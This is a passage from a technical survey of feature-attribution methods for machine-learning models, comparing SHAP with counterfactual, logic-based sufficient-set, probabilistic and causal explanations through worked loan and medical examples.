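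Counterfactual SHAP solves only part of the problem with the three small systems. If it explains the decision and uses the smallest changes that reverse that decision as its reference points, each feature in System 3 now gets 1/3, so A3 no longer looks irrelevant. But Systems 1 and 2 still both get 0.5, 0.5 and 0. System 1 has one reference point, in which A1 and A2 both change and share the credit. System 2 has two reference points. A1 gets all the credit in one and A2 gets it all in the other, so averaging them gives the same result as in System 1. Reporting the values for each reference point separately would distinguish the systems, but that amounts to listing the counterfactual explanations.

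### When attributions and counterfactuals coincide

A simple way to get importance scores from counterfactuals is to generate many of them and count how often each feature changes. Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, proved that these counts are the same as SHAP values under three conditions:

- SHAP explains the decision, not the score, and uses the counterfactuals as its reference points.
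- Each counterfactual divides a total of 1 equally among the features it changes, so a counterfactual with four changes gives each of them 1/4.
- Each counterfactual is maximally sparse, meaning that restoring any of the changed features to their original values, alone or together, also restores the original decision.

The third condition is the same as requiring that a counterfactual explanation contain nothing superfluous. The proof starts with one counterfactual that changes c features. SHAP reveals the applicant's actual values one at a time, and the decision switches back as soon as the first of the c features appears, so that feature gets all the credit. Each of the c features comes first in 1/c of the orders, so its SHAP value is 1/c, which is also its share of the count. Averaging over all the counterfactuals keeps the two equal.

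Maximal sparsity is sufficient for this result but not necessary. Suppose a system approves when at least two of three features are present, and a counterfactual removes all three. Removing two would have been enough to reverse the approval, but SHAP and the count still agree because symmetry gives each feature 1/3. Albini and colleagues state the exact condition for a single counterfactual, which amounts to requiring that all the changed features have equal SHAP values.

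They illustrate what can go wrong without sparsity. A system approves when A1 is present together with either A2 or both A3 and A4. The applicant has six features, and a counterfactual removes the first five:

| Method | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 | A6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP applied to the decision | 7/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares of the count | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0 |

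The system ignores A5, but the count gives it as much importance as A1. SHAP correctly gives it zero. This weakness of counting matters in practice because counterfactual generators sometimes change an irrelevant feature to make the result more realistic.

Three smaller changes would also have reversed the decision: removing A1 alone, A2 with A3, or A2 with A4. (The paper instead lists {A1, A2} and {A1, A3, A4}, but those are sets whose presence guarantees approval.) With the three smaller changes as counterfactuals, SHAP and the count both give 1/3 each to A1 and A2 and 1/6 each to A3 and A4. Removing superfluous changes therefore makes the methods agree, but it also makes A1 and A2 equally important, whereas SHAP previously gave A1 more than twice as much importance as A2.

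Albini and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale in experiments on three datasets. They compared feature rankings for 1,000 cases, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Making the counterfactuals maximally sparse had a large effect, with correlations between the rankings before and after of 0.43 to 0.84 for SHAP and 0.03 to 0.77 for the counts. Dividing each counterfactual's total equally hardly changed the rankings (0.97 to 0.99). With sparse counterfactuals, switching SHAP from explaining the score to explaining the decision also made little difference (0.94 to 0.97).

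The theorem concerns importance scores made from counterfactuals, so it does not mean that SHAP values contain the same information as the counterfactuals themselves. Systems 1 and 2 can satisfy all three conditions and still get the same values as each other.

The methods can still complement each other. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) uses Shapley values to find counterfactuals that need fewer changes.

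### Interaction scores

Interaction scores keep some of what averaging removes. To find out how features i and j work together when the features in a set T are already present, compare their joint effect with the sum of their separate effects:

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

The Shapley interaction index, whose general formula Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) give in *Faith-Shap*, is a weighted average of this quantity over all sets T that contain neither feature. With three features, the two possible sets have equal weight. For the decisions of the three small systems, the index gives:

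| System | A1 and A2 | A1 and A3 | A2 and A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

These scores distinguish all three systems. The −1 for System 1 means that A1 and A2 can replace each other, and the +1 for System 2 means that they affect the decision only together. In System 3, the scores also show that A3 affects the decision even though its SHAP value is zero.

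SHAP values and interaction scores for pairs of features do not always show which changes would reverse a decision. Suppose one system approves applicants who have an odd number of three features, and another approves those who have at least two. For an applicant with all three, every feature has a SHAP value of 1/3 and every pair has an interaction score of 0 in both systems. But the applicant would lose the first system's approval by losing any one feature, and the second's only by losing two.

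A complete list of interactions, including those among three or more features, would determine every decision. For System 1, the decision is A1 + A2 − A1·A2, and anyone can use that formula to calculate the outcome of any change. But the list can have an entry for every combination of features. The 12 features in the loan study have 66 pairs and 4,095 combinations, and the Facebook pages have over 58 million pairs.

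There is also no single correct way to score interactions. Tsai and colleagues explain that the conditions that single out the Shapley value for individual features allow many possible scores for groups. The Shapley interaction index violates completeness because it adds interaction scores to SHAP values that already sum to the whole gap. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) proposes an index that restores completeness. When limited to pairs, this index gives each feature only its effect by itself and divides larger interactions among the pairs. The scores are the same for the decisions of Systems 1 and 3: 1, 1 and 0 for the features, −1 for A1 with A2, and 0 for the other pairs. Faith-Shap, the index that Tsai and colleagues propose, uses the scores that best fit the value of every combination. Its scores differ between Systems 1 and 3 but not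 between the odd-number and at-least-two systems.

Interaction scores still help explain a score. *Explainable AI for Trees* examines a mortality model in which a systolic blood pressure of 180 adds more to the predicted risk of younger people than of older ones. Interaction values separate that difference from the general effect of blood pressure. Without a fast algorithm, the calculation can be slow. For a kidney disease model with 333 features, reliable estimates by sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time for SHAP values and more than three years for interaction values.

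*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) applies the idea to the step from a case to its counterfactual. It takes a counterfactual that another program has found and divides the change in score among the features that changed. SHAP would split each interaction equally, but Aumann-SHAP breaks every feature's change into small steps and gives more credit to the feature whose steps increase the interaction most. For the term x₁·x₂², with both features going from 0 to 1, the shares approach 1/3 for x₁ and 2/3 for x₂ as the steps shrink, matching Integrated Gradients. Among 138 applicants in a German credit dataset, this changed the order of the features for 17 (12.3%).

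Belahcen and Mussard treat these shares as correct and the equal split as biased. That is true only if the features move together at the same pace, a convention that may not match what an applicant does. Someone might open a bank account this month and take two years to repair a poor credit history. The final score is the same however the method divides credit between the features. An applicant who wants to know whether the account alone would be enough needs the system's decision on an application with only that change.

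## Sufficient and necessary sets of features

A counterfactual explanation tells a refused applicant what would have reversed the decision. An auditor looking at an approved loan may instead want to know which facts about the applicant were enough to secure the approval, regardless of the other information on the form. Researchers who apply formal logic to computer programs have developed a family of explanations that answer this question. They have also used these explanations to criticize SHAP, by constructing models in which the only feature that matters to a case gets a SHAP value of zero, while a feature that makes no difference gets a larger one.

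### Two kinds of set

Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a steady income and either savings or a guarantor, and an applicant has all three. Her income and savings together guarantee approval, because no change to the guarantor entry could lead to a refusal. Her income and guarantor guarantee it too. Each pair is a sufficient set, also called an abductive explanation. Formally, a set S of features guarantees the output f(v) of a case v if

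f(x) = f(v) for every input x that matches v on all the features in S

and S is a sufficient set if no smaller set within it also guarantees the output. When the output is a score, the analyst chooses a tolerance and treats two scores as equal if they differ by no more than that.

A contrastive set is a minimal set of features that could change the output by taking other values while the rest stay the same. The applicant's two contrastive sets are income alone, and savings together with the guarantor. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, call a feature relevant to a case if it belongs to at least one sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Income, savings and the guarantor are relevant, while the applicant's age is irrelevant because the bank ignores it. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) also distinguishes necessary features,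 which belong to every sufficient set. Only income is necessary here.

Anyone who knows all the contrastive sets can work out the sufficient sets, and vice versa. A sufficient set must share at least one feature with every contrastive set. Otherwise, changing the features in the contrastive set it missed could change the output while the sufficient set stayed fixed, so the guarantee would fail. The sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every contrastive set. In the loan example, the contrastive sets are {income} and {savings, guarantor}, so a sufficient set must include income and either savings or guarantor, which gives the two pairs above. The same procedure turns the pairs back into the contrastive sets. Logicians call this minimal hitting set duality, and Létoffé and colleagues trace it to Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faults. Because of this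 duality, a feature is relevant if and only if it belongs to some contrastive set.

A program can find a sufficient set by fixing every feature and then trying to release them one at a time. If it releases the guarantor first, approval is still certain, so that feature stays free. If it then releases savings as well, the applicant could have neither savings nor a guarantor, and the bank would refuse, so the program fixes savings again. It has to fix income again for a similar reason, and the result is {income, savings}. If it had released savings first, the result would have been {income, guarantor}.

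Checking whether a guarantee holds is the difficult step. For a decision tree, the program can check that the fixed features rule out the path to each leaf with a different output. For more complicated models, it can translate the model into logical formulas and have a solver find a counterexample or prove that none exists. Létoffé and colleagues report that fast algorithms exist for several kinds of model, but that finding even one sufficient set is computationally hard for others. Necessary features are easier to identify, since a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone could change the output. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) concludes that identifying them is computationally feasible for all reasonable models.

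### How contrastive sets differ from counterfactual explanations

Unlike a counterfactual explanation with fixed reference values, a contrastive set lets each feature take any value in its permitted range. The applicant in the earlier search would have got her loan if her balance and the loan amount had both been average, but neither change alone was enough. If a balance of $50,000 would by itself have secured the loan, then balance alone is a contrastive set and the pair is not.

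Every counterfactual explanation with fixed reference values therefore contains a contrastive set, which may be smaller. A refusal has a contrastive set even when the fixed-reference search finds no explanation, as long as the bank would approve somebody.

The drawback of this generality is that a contrastive set names features without giving target values. Telling an applicant that her balance could have changed the decision isn't much use if she doesn't know whether she needs $5,000 or $5 million. A solver that finds the set also finds at least one input that changes the decision, so a developer can report that input's values, but the definition doesn't require them to be realistic. Whether a set is contrastive also depends on the permitted range of values. If changing the balance cannot reverse a refusal when the range stops at $20,000, it may still do so when the range extends to $10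 million.

### A SHAP value of zero for the only relevant feature

Létoffé and colleagues illustrate the argument against SHAP with a model that has two yes/no features. It outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs −1/2 if x₂ = 0 and 3/2 if x₂ = 1. The case to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. Holding x₁ at 1 guarantees this output, whatever the value of x₂. The only sufficient set is {x₁}, which is also the only contrastive set, so x₂ is irrelevant.

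The SHAP calculation treats all four possible inputs as equally likely. The expected output is 3/4 if neither feature is known, 1 if only x₁ is known, 5/4 if only x₂ is known, and 1 if both are. Revealing x₁ first raises the expected output by 1/4, and revealing it second lowers the expected output by 1/4, so its SHAP value is 0. Revealing x₂ adds 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 1/4.

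Comparing the case with each reference input separately shows where these averages come from:

| Reference input | Its output | Gap to explain | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Marques-Silva and colleagues show that if the output is 1 − 6α at (0, 0) and 1 + 2α at (0, 1), the SHAP value is 0 for x₁ and α for the irrelevant feature x₂, where α can be as large as one likes. The value for x₁ is 0 because setting x₁ = 1 raises the output compared with (0, 0) and lowers it compared with (0, 1), and the two effects cancel.

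The exact zero depends on x₂ being 1 in half the reference cases. If x₂ is 1 in 30% of them, and x₁ is still evenly split and independent of x₂, the SHAP values are 0.1 for x₁ and 0.35 for x₂, so the irrelevant feature still has the larger value. At 90%, they are −0.2 and 0.05, and the relevant feature has the larger absolute value. These percentages do not affect which feature is relevant.

Huang and Marques-Silva showed in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that even exact SHAP values can be zero for relevant features and non-zero for irrelevant ones, sometimes both in the same case. More accurate sampling would therefore not solve the problem.

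Many real models produce continuous scores, so Létoffé and colleagues also give a version whose features range from 0 to 2 and whose output is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is a limit to how fast it can change. The output is still 1 whenever x₁ = 1, and the SHAP values at (1, 1) are again 0 and 0.25. However, x₂ is irrelevant here only because x₁ is fixed at exactly 1. At x₁ = 0.9, raising x₂ from 1 to 1.5 lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.55, so an analyst who knew x₁ only approximately would be wrong to ignore x₂.

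The problem also occurs in models not designed to show it. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) examines a decision tree adapted from a published medical study, with nine features such as age, neck stiffness and vomiting. For 151 of the 768 possible inputs (20%), at least one irrelevant feature had a larger absolute SHAP value than a relevant one. This is a strict test, because one small reversal near the bottom of the ranking counts as a failure. It also weights every input equally, however rare it is among patients.

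### Whether this is an error

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that SHAP fails to do what its users expect. It quotes earlier work on Shapley values as stating that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. The dummy condition guarantees this only for a feature that makes no difference when added to any set. In the two-feature model, x₂ makes a difference when added to the empty set, since learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4. It is irrelevant at (1, 1) but relevant at (0, 1), where changing it moves the output from 3/2 to −1/2.

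SHAP divides up the gap of 1/4 between this case's output and the average output, and inputs with x₂ = 1 have higher outputs on average. Relevancy, by contrast, concerns what could change this case's output. Reading the 0.25 to mean that changing x₂ would change this case's output is a mistake, and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is also a reason to avoid this kind of mistake.

Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. The examples justify reassessing claims about what kept a prediction the same or would have changed it. They are weaker evidence against claims about how a case differs from an average, which is what SHAP values measure.

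Logical sufficiency also has problems, because it must hold for every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. In Fernández-Loría and colleagues' sample of loans with a single rate and term, the amount determines the instalment, so a guarantee that holds for every real $5,000 loan may fail for an imaginary one with the instalments of a $28,000 loan. The sufficient set would then have to include both amount and instalment. Even if only realistic inputs are permitted, a single exception among millions defeats a guarantee. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) adds that logic-based methods rely on complex automated reasoners and that their results can be hard to communicate to decision-makers.

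### Corrected SHAP values

The critics blame SHAP's value function for these results and would keep Shapley's formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes a replacement, which Létoffé and colleagues define as

v(S) = 1 if S guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise.

Features are added in random order, and the one that completes a guarantee gets all the credit. For the approved loan, income completes the guarantee in four of the six orders, and savings and the guarantor each complete it in one, so the corrected values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Shapley and Martin Shubik used the same idea in 1954 to measure the power of voters on a committee, crediting whoever turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

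In the two-feature model, x₁ now gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. More generally, a feature's corrected value is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant, because an irrelevant feature never completes a guarantee and every relevant feature completes one in at least one order.

The three small systems from the comparison with counterfactuals show what this changes. In each system the case has all three features at 1, and the output is the decision to approve:

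| System | Sufficient sets | SHAP values for the decision | Corrected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {A1} and {A2} | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 2 | {A1, A2} | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 3 | {A1, A2, A3} | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The correction gives A3 credit in System 3, where losing it would reverse the decision. The sufficient sets distinguish all three systems, but the corrected values are still identical for Systems 1 and 2, even though losing A1 alone reverses the approval only in System 2. Fernández-Loría and colleagues' main objection to SHAP therefore applies to the corrected values as well.

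The corrected values also discard the size of each effect, except for whether it exceeds a tolerance that the analyst has to choose. System 1's decision is based on a score of 22, for which the SHAP values are 6, 6 and 10. Setting A1 or A2 to 0 lowers this score by 11, and setting A3 to 0 lowers it by 20. If the tolerance is less than 11, all three changes count, so each feature gets 1/3. With a tolerance of 15, the values become 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

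Létoffé and colleagues intended this. They require the values to stay the same when other numbers replace the outputs, as long as any output that differed from the case's output still does. This lets the method explain a classifier whose outputs are categories with no meaningful average, such as species of flower. The method is less suitable for a risk manager who wants to know what accounts for most of a score.

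Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, criticise the same all-or-nothing construction in database research, where it is used to measure the responsibility of individual facts for the answer to a query. Earlier work gave a set of facts the value 1 if it produced the answer and 0 otherwise, then applied Shapley's formula. Bienvenu and colleagues object that the resulting scores are hard to compute, even for simple queries, and hard to interpret. Averaging 1s and 0s that stand for true and false does not yield an amount of anything, and the relative scores of two facts can depend on facts that seem unrelated to either. They prefer a weighted count of the minimal sets of facts that support an answer.

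Other measures also turn sufficient sets into numbers. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) considers measures that depend only on the sufficient sets, and excludes the Shapley value because calculating it involves other sets too. The simplest measure counts the sufficient sets that contain each feature, which gives income 2 and the others 1 each in the loan example. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) also uses the Banzhaf index, which weights all sets of the other features equally instead of averaging over orders. With the corrected value function, it would give income 3/4 and the others 1/4 each. All these measures rank income first, but by different margins.

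### Estimating the corrected values

Calculating corrected values exactly takes too long for most models, so Marques-Silva and colleagues wrote nuSHAP, a program that estimates them. It draws random orders of the features and records which feature in each order completes a guarantee. It draws enough orders to keep the sampling error below a chosen limit with a chosen probability, which were 0.0015 and 98.5% in their experiments.

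nuSHAP tests each set against a sample of inputs whose outputs are known, because proving that a set guarantees the output would be too slow to repeat for every order of the features. A set passes if every sampled input that matches the case on all the features in the set also has the same output. Marques-Silva and colleagues describe the resulting explanations as accurate for the data but not for the model.

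This weakens their claim that nuSHAP is guaranteed not to mislead. Suppose the sample for the two-feature model contains every input except (0, 1). Every sampled input with x₂ = 1 then has an output of 1, so {x₂} passes the test, as does {x₁}. Each feature gets a corrected value of 1/2, although x₂ is irrelevant to the model. The guarantee holds if the sample includes all possible inputs, which is rarely feasible with more than a few features.

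### How much SHAP and nuSHAP disagree

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared SHAP's feature rankings with nuSHAP's on 11 datasets, using models ranging from logistic regression to neural networks. They explained 50 cases per dataset, except for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where they explained 20. Both programs used the same samples.

They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of a ranking. It is a weighted sum of the shares of features that two rankings have in common in the top one, the top two and so on, here up to the top five, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. These weights add up to 0.97, so two identical rankings would score 0.97, or 0.94 on the iris data, which have only four features. The overlap therefore couldn't reach 1 with these settings, though Marques-Silva and colleagues call it surprising that it never did.

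The table gives the mean overlap for each dataset. The last column gives the average overlap that two random rankings of that many features would produce.

| Dataset | Features | Overlap with SHAP | Overlap with SHAP, ignoring signs | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| corral | 6 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| spambase | 57 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
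| adult | 14 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| connect_4 | 42 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spectf | 44 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| dna | 180 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| clean1 | 166 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| coil2000 | 85 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Marques-Silva and colleagues' conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two methods fairly describes the result on MNIST and perhaps on coil2000. But the rankings agreed almost as closely as the measure allows on iris, and much more than random rankings would on most of the other datasets. It is fairer to ignore signs, because corrected values are never negative, and doing so raises the overlap on the dna data from 0.17 to 0.43.

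The methods still disagree substantially, and an analyst would often get a different list of top features from each. This disagreement is evidence of errors in SHAP only if nuSHAP's ranking is correct. For MNIST, nuSHAP used an average of about 2,930 sampled images to test guarantees involving 784 pixels, so its ranking may be unreliable.

### Degrees of sufficiency

A guarantee that fails for one input in a million may still be worth knowing about. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, replace the yes-or-no definitions with probabilities. For a condition c and an outcome y,

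probability of sufficiency = P(outcome is y, given that c holds)

probability of necessity = P(c holds, given that the outcome is y)

Suppose an analyst generates 1,000 altered applications, of which 200 have a balance below $5,000. The bank refuses 300 of the 1,000, including 180 of the 200 with low balances. The probability of sufficiency of a low balance for refusal is then 180/200 = 0.9, and its probability of necessity is 180/300 = 0.6. Both probabilities depend on how the analyst generates the applications.

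Watson and colleagues prove that SHAP's value function is a probability of sufficiency when the output is a yes-or-no decision. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the average output with the features in S held fixed is the probability of approval given those features. A feature's SHAP value is then the average amount by which adding the feature to S raises that probability. The corrected version replaces every probability below 1 with 0 before averaging, at least when every permitted input has some chance of occurring.

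This connection suggests a simpler repair for the two-feature model, which is to apply SHAP to whether the output equals 1. The probability that it does is 1/2 when x₁ is unknown and 1 when x₁ is known, whether or not x₂ is known, so x₁ gets 1/2 and x₂ gets 0. But this repair fails for a system that approves everyone except people with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. For an applicant with both features at 1, x₁ alone guarantees approval, so x₂ is irrelevant. Yet the SHAP values for the decision are 3/8 for x₁ and −1/8 for x₂. The value for x₂ is negative because x₂ = 1 makes approval less likely when x₁ is unknown.

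Watson and colleagues' method, LENS, searches for the smallest sets whose probability of sufficiency exceeds a threshold. They tried it on a neural network that classified film reviews as positive or negative and had wrongly labelled "read book forget movie" as positive. LENS found that "read", "forget" and "movie" were together sufficient for the positive label, and that replacing any one of them with the neutral word "plate" would change the label to negative. These results fit the pattern expected from duality, since a set that overlaps with three single-word contrastive sets must contain all three words.

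They also compared LENS with SHAP on German credit data and on spam emails. For every number of features from one to nine, the best set LENS found had a higher probability of sufficiency than SHAP's top features. LENS selects sets by this measure, so the result is weak evidence about which explanation is better overall. But it shows that the features with the largest SHAP values are not always the most sufficient set.

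Anchors, an earlier method that looks for a single nearly sufficient rule, is a fairer comparison because it has the same aim as LENS. With a threshold of 0.9, Anchors fell short in 14 of 100 credit cases, while LENS met the threshold in all of them. However, LENS has to go through every combination of features, which is impractical for images. For the spam emails, Watson and colleagues reduced each message to ten components, such as the sender and the subject line.

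*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* measures both properties in terms of the score. A set is nearly sufficient if the average score with the set held fixed is close to the case's score. It is nearly necessary if averaging over the set, while holding everything else fixed, brings the score close to the overall average. The user chooses a weight α between 0 and 1, and the method looks for a small set that minimises

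α × (gap in sufficiency) + (1 − α) × (gap in necessity)

In the two-feature model, {x₁} has a sufficiency gap of 0 and a necessity gap of 0.5, while {x₂} has a gap of 0.25 for both. The best single feature is x₁ if the user gives more weight to sufficiency and x₂ if the user gives more weight to necessity, even though x₂ is irrelevant under the logic-based definition. "Necessary" here means that the score returns to the average without the feature, not that the feature belongs to every sufficient set. Like SHAP, this measure depends on the reference values.

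### Testing the top-ranked features

In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) tested whether the features that SHAP and LIME rank highest are necessary or sufficient. They used 200 cases from each of three datasets: Adult-Income (8 features), LendingClub (8 features) and German-Credit (20 features). To test necessity, they let a counterfactual generator change only one of the top three features and recorded how often it reversed the prediction. To test sufficiency, they held the same feature fixed, let the others change, and recorded how far the generator's success rate fell. The rate would fall to zero if the feature guaranteed the prediction.

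On German-Credit, no single top-three feature had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three reversed the prediction almost every time. On both German-Credit and Adult-Income, sufficiency was close to zero, because the generator could nearly always reverse the prediction without changing the top-ranked feature. Holding all top three features fixed made little difference.

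LendingClub was a partial exception because it includes a loan grade that the lender bases on several other facts about the borrower. LIME ranked this grade first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual. Even here, the sufficiency of the top feature was below 20% when Mothilal and colleagues used DiCE as the generator.

The tests can understate how necessary a single feature is. Mothilal and colleagues asked for up to eight different counterfactuals per case and counted how many the generator found. A yes/no feature has only one other value, so it can supply at most one of the eight, and its necessity score cannot exceed 12.5% even if changing it always reverses the prediction. On German-Credit, they also compared one feature with the other 17 together, which offer far more ways to reverse a prediction. The sufficiency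 results are less affected by these problems and are good evidence that a top-ranked feature seldom determines a prediction by itself, although a high SHAP or LIME ranking does not imply that it does.

Features that SHAP or LIME ranked higher tended to have higher necessity. This pattern was weaker in a hospital dataset with more than 200 features, where the model predicted which emergency patients would be admitted. SHAP ranked demographic features highest, LIME ranked the patient's main complaint highest, and DiCE most often changed measurements taken at triage. Changing the feature that LIME ranked third reversed more predictions than changing the one it ranked first.

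## Correlated features and causal explanations

For loans with the same rate and term, the instalment depends only on the amount, but SHAP software usually doesn't account for such links. To measure the amount's contribution to a refusal, it may combine a $28,000 loan with the instalment from someone else's $5,000 loan and run the model on an application that could never exist. It could use only instalments that fit the amount, but then it can credit a feature that the model doesn't use. The right choice depends partly on whether the explanation is about the model alone or also about how the features affect one another in the world.

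### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

Marginal SHAP draws the absent features from all the reference cases. Conditional SHAP draws them only from cases that match the known features. If S is the set of known features and R is the rest, the two value functions are

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The two are the same when the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues show how they differ with a model whose score is simply x₁, so that it ignores x₂. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal. For the case (1, 1), the expected scores are:

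| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Marginal SHAP gives x₁ the full 0.5 and x₂ nothing, while conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.25. Everyone with x₂ = 1 also has x₁ = 1, so learning either value reveals the score. In conditional SHAP, whichever feature is added first therefore gets the full 0.5, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature half of it.

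Janzing and colleagues consider the conditional result a mistake, because a non-zero value no longer implies that the model uses the feature. Setting the model's input x₂ to 1 does not change x₁, so they argue that x₁ should keep its ordinary distribution, as it does in marginal SHAP. If they are right, SHAP should be defined by the marginal averages that Lundberg and Lee used only as an approximation, and researchers who try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately are making it worse.

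However, an auditor may want to know about features that the model does not use. Suppose x₁ is an applicant's neighbourhood and x₂ is her ethnicity. Marginal SHAP correctly shows that the model ignores ethnicity but, unlike conditional SHAP, gives no hint that neighbourhood is a perfect substitute for ethnicity.

### Copies and impossible inputs

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice a catch-22. Conditional SHAP requires a statistical model of how the features are related, and errors in that model become errors in the explanation. Conditional SHAP's results also depend on which features the analyst includes.

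To see why, suppose a system outputs 1 for applicants who have a steady income and belong to a favoured group, and 0 for everyone else. Half the applicants have a steady income, half belong to the group, and the two are independent. For an applicant with both, each feature has a SHAP value of 0.375. Now add a third feature, membership of a club that admits everyone in the group and nobody else. Conditional SHAP gives 0.417 to income and 0.167 each to the group and the club. An auditor who included the club would therefore find less than half as much reliance on the group as one who left it out, although the system's decisions are the same in both audits. The values for the group and the club add up to less than the original 0.375 because some of the credit has moved to income.

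Marginal SHAP avoids this if the model does not use the club, but it requires running the model on impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with a feature that is the product of two others. Marginal SHAP fills in that feature independently of the other two, so its value almost never equals their product, and the model was not trained on such inputs.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, works out the consequences for a model with a bend in it. In a simple version, x₁ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, x₂ is 1 if x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the score is x₁·x₂. Every real case therefore scores x₁ if x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. At x₁ = −2 the score is 0, but marginal SHAP also runs the model on the impossible combination x₁ = −2 and x₂ = 1, and gets −2. The resulting SHAP values are −0.70 for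 x₁ and +0.30 for x₂. A program that calculated max(0, x₁) would give the same score in every possible case, but its SHAP values at x₁ = −2 would be −0.40 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

Janzing and colleagues could rightly reply that these are different programs and that the values correctly describe the difference, but an applicant has no reason to care how a bank's model would treat an application that nobody could submit. Kumar and colleagues also note that marginal explanations can be deliberately manipulated because they depend on the model's scores for impossible inputs.

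### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep Shapley's formula but use a third value function:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The do-operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference, means setting a feature instead of observing it. If we observe a temperature of 25°C, it is probably summer, but heating a street to 25°C would not change the season. Janzing and colleagues apply the operator to the model's inputs, where setting one does not change the others. Heskes and colleagues apply it to the features in the world, so setting a feature also changes whatever it causes.

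The explanation now depends on why the features are correlated. For the model that uses only x₁, the values for x₁ and x₂ are:

| Why the features are equal | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |
| x₂ causes x₁ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Something else causes both | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |

If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ doesn't change x₁, so the score stays the same. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also makes x₁ equal to 1 and raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1. x₂ gets half the credit for this increase because it comes first in half of the feature orderings. When it comes second, x₁ is already 1, so setting x₂ doesn't change the score.

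Heskes and colleagues also divide each value into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the expected score when the feature takes its actual value and the distribution of the other absent features stays the same. The indirect effect is the further change when that distribution shifts in response. In the second row of the table, the 0.25 for x₁ is entirely direct and the 0.25 for x₂ is entirely indirect. Marginal SHAP includes only direct effects.

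Their main example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. To simplify, suppose the model predicts 200 more rentals for each extra degree and ignores the season, and that the average temperature is 15°C over the year but 5°C in December. On a December day at 13°C, the prediction is 400 rentals below average. Marginal SHAP gives −400 to temperature and nothing to the season, as it would on any other day at 13°C. Causal Shapley values give −1,000 to the season and +600 to temperature, which reflects that the day was cold for the year but warm for December.

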